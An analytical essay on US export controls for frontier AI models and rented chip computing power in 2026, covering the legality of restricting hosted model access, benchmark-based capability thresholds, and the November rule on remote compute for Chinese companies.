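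Woodward and Rogoyski stress that allied businesses and governments had no warning and no contractual remedy. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models as a backup. Open-weight models are an imperfect backup because the best of them trail in cybersecurity, where the June order did the most damage.

Some of the disruption continued after the order ended. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, which Anthropic then sends to its older Opus 4.8 model. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that some users noticed worse performance within days.

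### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreign person regardless of country.

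These powers apply only if something has been exported or transferred. When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the model runs on a server and only the answer goes to Canada, not the model weights. BIS had held in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS didn't already have that power.

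For a foreign user inside the United States, the legal question is whether Anthropic has "released" technology under section 734.13. The essay in Harvard Law Review compares a hosted model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. The Commerce Department's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing to Claude. But the department could have restricted mass collection of answers without stopping a Canadian programmer from using the models at all.

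The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, under which an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That theory might justify blocking certain answers, but it is a poor basis for the June order, which restricted the models as a whole and named no such items.

The department had a stronger case for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because some of them work directly with the weights, and giving someone access to the weights is probably a release. Yet those employees were among the first people the government exempted.

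Section 734.7 excludes widely disseminated software from the export regulations, which Harvard Law Review calls a plausible defence for Anthropic. However, the exception fits open-weight models better, because anyone could use Fable 5 but nobody could download it. If Congress left the exception unchanged, a developer could escape a future capability limit by publishing its model's weights, the only kind of release that cannot be reversed.

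No court has settled the question. Legion sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that the model's answers were "informational materials", which a separate emergency-powers law protects. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could send another such letter on the same untested theory.

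### Building a threshold from test results

An administration official described a threshold of sorts behind the June order, telling Axios that other models were not a threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This bar was an existing product, like the H20 in the bill that used it as the threshold for chips, but developers couldn't tell which of a model's abilities would count.

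Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria the department had used, whether it had held every model to the same standard, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical parameters in category 0Y521, a temporary part of the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified.

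The July 2026 test of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI suggests what those parameters might be. The test's 41 software flaws came from ExploitBench, which awards partial marks for progress towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models as 76%. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5.

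A regulator could draw several reasonable lines through these results:

| Possible threshold | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 50% on ExploitBench | Below (32%) | Above (76%) |
| Gains full control in at least one of the 41 tasks | Below (none) | Above (20 on average) |
| Completes half the network's steps on average | Above (17 of 32) | Above (28.5 of 32) |
| Finishes the network at least once in ten attempts | Above (once) | Above (six or seven times for the best) |

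Under the Stanford method, an ExploitBench threshold set in July had to be above 32%, because anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3. A threshold between 32% and 76% would have covered the American models but not Kimi K3. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as AISI estimated, one of them should reach 76% between November 2026 and February 2027, leaving no such range.

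Unlike a chip's TPP, the scores are also subject to sampling error. With only 41 tasks, a score of 32% has a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points either way, by a rough calculation. A developer whose model scored 45% under a 50% limit couldn't be confident that a different set of tasks would give the same legal result.

A rule would also have to fix the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

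1 − (1 − p)^n

At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give 90%. Repeated attempts therefore make up for much of the difference between a weak model and a strong one, provided that nobody notices the failures. The test network had no defenders to notice them, and the testers imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A real company would have a chance to stop the attacker after the first failure that sets off an alarm, so the result overstates how dangerous a model with a low success rate is.

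Tests become obsolete even faster than chip limits. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended test network. In December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, though the network was well secured and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168. The result somewhat overstates the models' ability, because they faced no active defenders and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

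The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on that network, so success rates went from zero to 100% within one major generation of OpenAI's models, with no intermediate scores at which a regulator could have set a limit. The test can still separate GPT-6 Astra from weaker models, but it can't show which of two models that always succeed is more dangerous. Measuring the cost of a successful attack would help, because the cost can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%. AISI also groups its short tasks into four levels of difficulty, which makes it easier to raise a limit without designing a new test.

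### Safeguards on or off, and who runs the test

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath, so they would get the same score with their safeguards off. With safeguards on, Fable 5 would score much lower. The Kimi K3 testers left the American models' safeguards off to measure maximum ability. For an export rule, the right setting depends on what the foreign user gets. Someone who obtains the weights can remove the safeguards, so the score with safeguards off matters. Customers who use the model over the internet get it with safeguards on, so a rule for them should use the score measured that way, plus some allowance for bypasses. The June order applied the same requirement to both kinds of access and to both models.

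Anthropic has proposed a way to estimate how large that allowance should be. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Comparing a bypass with existing tools is much like testing for foreign availability, and officials could have used that comparison in June. The scale has no numerical limits yet, and it would be used to assess the products of the companies drafting it.

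Every possible tester has a conflict of interest or a practical difficulty. Developers know their models best but want to sell them. Amazon, which found the Fable 5 bypass, is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. CAISI belongs to the department that issues the licences. Even a neutral tester needs access, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that the testers could run only some of their cybersecurity tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted.

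A second tester can partly make up for these weaknesses. The security company Irregular tested Kimi K3 separately and reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model did clearly better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, but produced no verified solutions on Irregular's harder set of problems. Irregular agreed with the governments that Kimi K3 was a real advance, but a legal threshold of one solved problem from the harder set would have exempted the model.

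### Open-weight models and the voluntary review

Ten days before the June order, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review, in which developers can give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Federal agencies had until August to work out how to assess models' cyber capabilities.

After 12 June the review was still formally voluntary, but companies had little real choice about it. One person told Axios that the letter to Anthropic had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because no company would want to defy the White House. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't consider the process quite optimal.

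In *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, Hess (2026) reported in August that the review exempted American open-weight models and that the White House had no plans to publish its framework. The exemption does little harm for now, because users can already download Chinese models that are stronger than the American ones.

This approach would be much harder to defend if an American company decided to publish the weights of a leading model. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours of receiving the letter, but nobody could withdraw weights that thousands of people had copied. An open-weight model therefore needs a review before release more than a hosted one does. Publishing the framework would also let a developer find out before training whether it could release the model.

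American export law can't do much about a model that a Chinese company has already published. Moonshot isn't an American exporter, and a licence requirement wouldn't remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For the next Chinese model, the most obvious chokepoint is the computing power needed to train it, including American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

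## The November 2026 limit on rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent an H100 in Malaysia even if it couldn't buy one. Renting out a chip didn't count as exporting it because BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 covered rented computing power as well as software, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

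The 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China closed only part of this gap. Alibaba couldn't buy H100s for a data centre in Jakarta, but an Indonesian company could buy the same chips and rent all of them to Alibaba. The Wall Street Journal described a similar deal in November 2025. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, and the customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up.

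### What the rule requires

Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Officials review applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal.

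The limit applies to the computing power these customers get, not to the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to Tencent without a licence, but an operator with only 1,000 needs a licence to rent Tencent all 1,000.

BIS still doesn't treat renting as an export in itself. It controls the chips, and the licence requirement can apply at three points:

- **Before the sale.** The seller needs a licence if it knows about the planned use.
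- **After the sale.** A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence if it later goes above the limit with Chinese ones. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export.
- **For existing services.** A data centre that was already above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

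American export law defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the customers will be. But a seller that asks and gets a plausible lie probably hasn't broken the rule.

The rule covers exports to overseas data centres and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to affect a data centre in Texas that rents chips to a Chinese company. This makes some sense, because American officials can inspect that data centre and demand its records.

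### What 12 million TPP can do

The table expresses the limit as a number of chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks are slightly faster than the separately sold B200, which scores 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the limit | Racks of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 |

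INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of TPP. Blackwell Ultra scores higher than the ordinary Blackwell because it is faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models. It is no faster at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic they mostly use for training. A Chinese developer that rents Blackwell Ultras up to the limit therefore gets a third less training power than one that rents ordinary Blackwells.

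For 16-bit training, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At 40% of that peak, training takes:

| Training compute | Time at the limit |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 39 days |
| 10^25 operations | 386 days |
| 10^26 operations | 10.6 years |

In theory, 8-bit arithmetic could halve these times. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8 bits but reached only about 35% of its chips' 16-bit peak speed, so the table doesn't overstate training times. On 758 chips, V3's main training run would have taken 146 days instead of 54.

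In its introduction to the rule, BIS says it is preventing the use of chips at a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models. For training, 12 million is a reasonable limit. It rules out the largest runs, which would take ten years, longer than any company would wait. A company willing to wait a shorter time could still train a model like V3, which was among China's best in early 2025 but was well behind by late 2026.

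The number makes much less sense as a limit on running models. One server with eight H200s has enough memory to hold all of V3 and uses about 1% of the limit. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that it was serving all its users with about 1,800 H800s on average, so a developer renting just under the limit could run a service about 40% as large. The developer could also improve an existing model. The additional training that turned V3 into R1 would take about eight days on 758 chips.

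The new limit is less than half of what a small buyer could have received each year without a licence under the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. It is also tiny compared with the direct sales to China that the government has been willing to approve. If the 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent by May 2026 were all H200s, they had about 200 times the computing power that a data centre in Malaysia can now rent to Tencent without a licence. However, Tencent could rent newer chips in Malaysia than BIS would let it buy.

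The limit of 12 million looks far too low by the Stanford studies' test of foreign availability, since about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips have the same total score and Huawei planned to make 600,000 of them in 2026. But that test suits a threshold for a single machine better than a limit on total computing power. In the 1990s, a laboratory that could buy a good enough computer locally gained little from an American one. A Chinese AI developer that has bought every Huawei chip it can get still wants more computing power, so a limit on renting can hold it back as long as chips are scarce in China.

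### Counting by customer, site or network

BIS counts computing power across "linked data centres", facilities that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole. A company that rents 4,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers from each of four data centres in Malaysia would need a licence if the centres were linked, because the total would be 16,000,000 TPP. If they weren't linked, each would be well below the limit.

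Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could get below the limit this way, but it would give up much of the training capability that worries BIS, because the chips in one training run have to exchange results constantly. Separation does little to restrict other work. A developer can answer its users' questions from ten unconnected sites almost as well as from one, and it can also spread out its experiments or have each site generate practice answers for reinforcement learning.

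Splitting a training run between distant sites is getting easier too. In a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites combine their changes only occasionally, so they communicate about 500 times less than usual. For a model of V3's size (671 billion parameters), sending the changes at one byte per parameter takes nine minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Sites that do this every three hours lose about 5% of their time. The early experiments used far smaller models, so the method may not work as well at this size. If it does, a developer could rent 11,000,000 TPP from each of ten companies, and whether the limit applied would depend largely on whether BIS considers data centres linked when the customer, rather than the operators, connects them.

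A limit on each customer's worldwide total would prevent this and fit BIS's aim better. But the operator of a data centre in Malaysia doesn't know how much its customer is renting in Brazil, so BIS would have to collect reports on every large rental and add up each customer's total itself.

The limit's reach also depends on whether an operator counts its Chinese customers together or separately. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing power for "companies", Wiley says "an entity", and BIS uses both forms in its introduction. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 5,000,000 TPP from one data centre, they exceed the limit together but not separately. Counting them together makes it harder for one company to avoid the limit by renting through several subsidiaries, but it also catches harmless customers, since unrelated companies aren't going to train a model together.

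The limit does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds it, although at 40% of peak speed the chips would complete only 3.4 × 10^22 operations. One that rents 750 for a year stays below the limit, and at the same speed could complete 9.4 × 10^24 operations, about 270 times as many. BIS could instead have limited chip-hours, which are closer to training compute and which cloud companies already record for billing. But exporters would then have had to predict how long each customer would keep renting.

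### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires a licence to send any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says there is a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. It can add more countries without writing a new rule. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States don't need this licence as long as monthly reports are filed.

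Microsoft can import chips to Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. BIS can investigate and punish Microsoft more easily, which is a fair reason to trust it more, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Microsoft still needs a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies from Malaysia.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time, including its control on model weights. Exporters no longer have to work out which parts of an unenforced rule still apply. They can again send H100s to Poland without a licence, unless the chips are for a Chinese-owned company or a data centre covered by the new limit.

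### Objections and doubts about enforcement

The day after BIS released the text, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had warned its customers they could face legal action for serving Chinese clients. To comply, an operator has to find out who ultimately owns each customer, including those who rent through a reseller, and then keep track of the total as customers come and go.

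Operators are also worried about how the rule treats their past business. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. In May 2026, BIS had issued guidance telling genuine data-centre operators that they didn't have to stop using chips they already had. A company that relied on this guidance and the 2009 opinion has good reason to object if BIS now suggests that its business was illegal. BIS used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment, so operators have to comply even while they contest it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

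Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries. Some of the five governments had already acted. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers suspected of containing Nvidia chips, and Malaysia has required permits to re-export American AI chips since July 2025. BIS now threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. The threat might make them more careful, but a government could lose trade for failing to notice who was logging in to a private company's computers.

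Illegal renting is hard to detect. An inspector looking for smuggled chips can count the chips in a data centre and see whether any are missing, but chips rented to a Chinese company will all still be in their racks. For the same reason, requiring chips to report their location, as some members of Congress want, would help against smuggling but not against illegal renting. BIS would need contracts, payment records and usage logs, most of which are in other countries. In 2025 CNAS pointed out that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

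A customer can also move its headquarters, as Manus did. An AI developer that moved and had no Chinese parent might be able to rent chips without limit. But the rule requires data centres to check for Chinese ownership and control, so moving the registered office alone may not be enough.

The threat to existing services is probably the easiest part to enforce. A large data centre needs new chips every few years, and losing access to them would cost it more than losing a few Chinese customers. The threat works less well against a company set up to serve one Chinese client, because that company may never need to buy chips again.

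### Whether the rule came too late

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule but said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". BIS had known about the problem since at least October 2023, when it asked for comments on remote access. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The AI Diffusion Rule included limits on renting, but the government dropped the whole rule in May 2025.

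BIS finally acted the week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Stan instead describes a suspicion that Megaspeed passed on the chips themselves. Smuggling chips to China was already illegal, but renting out access to them was generally legal if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent.

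Dille's (2026) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have sped it up, but Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* shows that officials were already planning it in August. BIS also stressed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This suggests that the White House didn't want to leave the rule to BIS, or that BIS didn't want responsibility for the result.

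Chinese developers can't stockpile rented computing power, but the delay gave them time to train models before the deadline. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that was already serving a Chinese customer could complete about 6 × 10^25 operations in the 90 days before the deadline, and regulators could not take back the resulting model.

The rule may still have a large effect on later models. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas data centres entirely. If each new Moonshot model is three months behind the American leaders when it comes out, the lag grows to nine months before the next release on a six-month schedule, and to 15 months on a 12-month schedule. The average lag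 would therefore rise from six months to nine, or more if Moonshot also had to train smaller models.

Moonshot may still have some access, because it can rent up to the limit from each unconnected operator and BIS may grant some licences. At the limit, it would take just under four months to train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2, which used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot also has an interest in how people see the rule. Predicting serious harm from it might encourage Washington to keep it, but could also help Moonshot get Huawei chips or government support at home.

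### The annual defence bill

Congress may tighten the controls further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give limits like this one a firmer legal basis. As of 3 December, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill but were seeking President Trump's approval first, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). They had reason to seek it, since Congress had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous year's bill after the White House opposed it.
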